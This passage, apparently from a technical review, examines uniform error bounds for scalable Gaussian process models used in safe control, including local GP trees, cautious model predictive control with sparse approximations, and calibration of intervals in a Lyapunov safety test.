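Two inputs to the guarantee would be harder to obtain on a real pendulum. Jagdt and colleagues estimated B from noise-free samples of g, which only a simulation provides. They also fitted the kernel and the noise variance to the initial data, whereas the theorem assumes both are fixed in advance. Capone and colleagues compute a range of plausible kernel parameters from the data without user-supplied limits, but their method is for an exact GP.

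The width of the interval also affects how well a controller works. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds for exact models on a safe control task with bounded noise and up to 1,000 measurements. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, which has the same noise term as the bound for the trigonometric model, led to the lowest success rate. A scalable model with this bound needs more data to become useful, although it can also process more.

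### Earlier scalable methods with uniform bounds

Some scalable GP methods already had uniform bounds, which hold at all inputs at once, when Jagdt and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none did. BKB's 2019 bound for an inducing-point model holds at every input and in every round, even when the learner chooses its data adaptively. The work on heavy-tailed payoffs from the same year gives a confidence bound for quadrature Fourier features. Jagdt and colleagues cite Burt and colleagues only for pointwise errors, but a small KL divergence controls the mean and variance at all inputs together, so the exact GP's uniform bound carries over to the sparse model.

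Their method has practical advantages over BKB. It uses no random draws, and the user knows the largest approximation error before the run. The features also stay the same from one control step to the next, which suits a solver that must evaluate the model many times within milliseconds. BKB's inducing points adapt to the data, so their number need not grow exponentially with the dimension, but a controller would need to redraw them as it learns.

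### Local models

Another scalable method with a uniform bound divides the data among many small exact GPs. *Gaussian Process-Based Real-Time Learning for Safety Critical Applications* (Lederer, Ordóñez Conejo and colleagues, 2021) arranges these models in a tree. When a model reaches a limit, such as 100 measurements, the algorithm splits its region in two and distributes the measurements between two new models. Near the boundary it assigns them at random, with probabilities that change gradually from one side to the other. The prediction at z is a weighted average of the predictions of the few models active there, with weights wⱼ(z) that sum to 1. Under mild conditions on the splits, an update takes on the order of ln n operations and a prediction takes on the order of (ln n)².

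The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If every local model has a valid interval of width β, then

|g(z) − Σ wⱼ(z) μⱼ(z)| ≤ Σ wⱼ(z) |g(z) − μⱼ(z)| ≤ β Σ wⱼ(z) σⱼ(z).

Each local model is an exact GP for its own data. Because it ignores the other measurements, its variance is at least as large as that of the full GP. All the local intervals must hold at the same time, so the proof divides δ by the number of models. For 500 models, δ = 0.05, R = √λ and a log determinant of 20, this raises the noise term in β from 5.1 to 6.2.

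The limit on each model's size restricts how narrow the interval can become. With k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.1, no set of 100 measurements can reduce the standard deviation below 0.032. If β is 8, the interval always extends at least 0.25 on either side of the mean, however much data the system collects. A larger limit would allow a narrower interval but require more computation.

The published theorem builds on an exact-GP bound from *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) and assumes that g is a random draw from the GP. Lederer and colleagues note that bounds for functions with limited RKHS norm carry over in the same way. However, this transfer needs care when data are collected adaptively. If the algorithm places a split according to the inputs collected so far, inputs chosen after a measurement can affect which model receives it, and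 those inputs may depend on the measurement's noise. The self-normalised inequality does not allow this dependence, but fixing the boundaries before the run avoids the problem.

The method is fast even in high dimensions. On 44,484 measurements from a robot arm with 21 inputs, updates took about 0.17 milliseconds and predictions 0.12. A model with 200 random Fourier features took 1.6 milliseconds for updates and 0.17 for predictions. In a simulated control task, the controller took a new measurement whenever the interval was too wide for the current tracking error. The exact GP fell behind real time after about 120 of the 200 seconds. The local models kept up but needed 1,741 measurements, compared with 1,310 for the exact GP.

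For this controller, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the distance from the planned trajectory eventually falls below a limit proportional to the width of the interval. This keeps the system within its constraints only if the trajectory stays far enough from them and the initial deviation doesn't violate them. The networked version by Lederer and colleagues uses the same kind of limit to save memory on a wearable robot. It keeps on board only the local models the robot might need near its planned path and stores the rest in the cloud. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) gives a similar error bound for another collection of local models, and this bound holds however the method chooses the weights.

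### Cautious control without a strict guarantee

Many controllers use sparse GPs with no bound on the approximation error. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) uses FITC and, at every time step, moves the inducing points onto the trajectory planned in the previous step, because the next plan usually lies close to it. The sparse model then matches the exact one best where the controller needs predictions.

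A planned trajectory may lead into regions without data, and inducing points there can make the model overconfident. In the earlier example with a hundred measurements at 0 and one inducing point at 2, FITC predicts 9.3 at the inducing point with a standard deviation of 0.61, whereas the exact GP predicts 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.99. This extreme case is unlikely because a plan starts from the current state, where recent data usually lie, but no theorem rules out milder cases.

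The controller approximates each predicted state by a Gaussian distribution and keeps its mean two standard deviations away from each limit. If all the approximations were exact, each constraint would have a 2.28 per cent chance of violation at each step. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation would be 90 per cent. Hewing and colleagues say they chose approximations that need little computation "at the cost of strict guarantees".

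When several limits apply at once, the 2017 version also prints a formula that would make the safety margin negative. For four limits and a required probability of 0.95, it uses the Gaussian quantile for 0.95/4 instead of the correct 1 − 0.05/4. The underwater vehicle example does not use this formula because it treats each limit separately.

In that example, a simulated vehicle had to change its pitch angle to 30 degrees and later to 45 without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. The GP modelled friction as a function of two velocities and used the 30 most recent data points. A linear controller without a GP violated the pitch limit during both changes, and the GP controller did much better. An exact GP with 30 points is already fast, so this example is a weak test of the sparse approximation. Hewing and colleagues also ran their method on miniature race cars, where the controller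 had 20 milliseconds for each decision.

### Sparse models in a Lyapunov safety test

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, by Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, uses a GP in a Lyapunov-based safety test. At each step, the controller looks for an input that is close to a standard linear controller's and makes the Lyapunov function V decrease for every g in the GP's interval. A slack variable in the optimisation lets the controller relax this condition, at a penalty, when no input satisfies it, so the safety guarantee applies only when the slack is zero.

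The theory uses a β that depends on B and the information gain, but the experiments use 2.54 and 2.80. The second value equals √(2 ln 50), which a simple Gaussian tail bound gives for three water levels and the stated risk of 0.06. That bound has no term for B or the information gain.

Tonini and colleagues then replace the exact GP with FITC models and add no term for the approximation error. They check the result by counting how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contain the test values. The first system has two states, and its unknown part is a quadratic function of one of them.

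| Model | Root-mean-square error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.41 | 90% |
| 10 inducing points | 0.67 | 90% |
| 20 inducing points | 3.23 | 5% |
| 30 inducing points | 2.35 | 15% |
| 40 inducing points | 1.81 | 10% |

The models with 20 to 40 inducing points failed mainly because their predicted means were wrong. The reported R² values imply that predicting the average test value every time would have given an error of about 0.72, well below theirs. More inducing points should normally bring a sparse model closer to the exact one, so the fitting probably failed. All the coverage figures are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests a test set of 20 points. If so, the exact GP's 90 per cent coverage is 18 points out of 20, and its true coverage could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The data are therefore weak evidence for small differences between models, but they clearly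 show that the three worst were unusable.

The second system consists of three connected water tanks. The table shows the coverage for each tank.

| Model | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 inducing points | 80.5% | 72.5% | 93% | 82% |
| 20 inducing points | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 40 inducing points | 100% | 83% | 100% | 94.3% |

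On tank 2, one interval in six missed the test value, even though the average coverage of 94 per cent was close to the target. The safety condition requires valid intervals for all three tanks, so excess coverage on tanks 1 and 3 cannot make up for the shortfall on tank 2.

The exact GP took 66.5 seconds on average, and the sparse models took about 0.03 seconds. But the exact GP had only 200 data points, and factorising a 200 × 200 matrix takes a few milliseconds. Most of the 66.5 seconds must have gone into something else, such as fitting the kernel, so the comparison does not show that exact predictions are too slow for these tanks.

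Tonini and colleagues observed no constraint violations in 12 iterations on the first system or in five on the tanks, which covered about 2,000 seconds. They do not say whether these runs used the exact or the sparse model. In the first three iterations on the two-state system, coverage was only 37 per cent, yet no violation occurred. The absence of violations is therefore poor evidence that the intervals were valid. The tank test was also fairly easy, since even the controller without a safety layer only briefly let one level fall to 44.8 per cent, just below the 45 per cent limit.

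### Calibration in place of a proof

Tonini and colleagues propose calibration to correct intervals that are too narrow. They multiply the standard deviation by a factor of at least 1, chosen so that at least 95 per cent of the intervals μ ± 1.96σ contain the values in a validation set. They state that this preserves the guarantee as long as the validation data are separate and the factor changes only between runs. This is true if the original interval was valid, because a valid interval stays valid when widened. But the sparse model had no valid interval before calibration, and calibration does not give it one.

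Validation data can only come from inputs that the controller was allowed to try, but the safety test depends on inputs it has not tried yet. In the earlier example with a linear kernel, the learner measured 28 at (1, 1), and its only inducing point was at (1, 0). If all the validation data are noise-free measurements at (1, 1), the calibration factor is 1.24. With β = 2.8, the lower bound at (1, −1) is then 21.8, although the true value there is −2. The bound is too high because the mean is off by 27 at (1, −1), which the validation set does not cover.

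Small validation sets make this harder. With 20 points, the factor must be large enough for the intervals to cover 19 of them. New points from the same distribution then fall inside the intervals about 90 per cent of the time on average, and there is a 7 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 80 per cent. Even exactly 95 per cent coverage would apply to one prediction at a time, whereas the safety theorem requires the intervals to hold at all states simultaneously.

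Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, write that researchers used such substitutes because the rigorous bounds available at the time were too conservative to be useful. Calibration is still useful as a test for rejecting models. It would have exposed the three models that failed on the two-state system, and a separate factor for each tank would have revealed the problem on tank 2. For a controller that must not fail, a designer can apply this test first and then use an interval with a proven allowance for the approximation error, such as the trigonometric bound or the checked β for inducing points.
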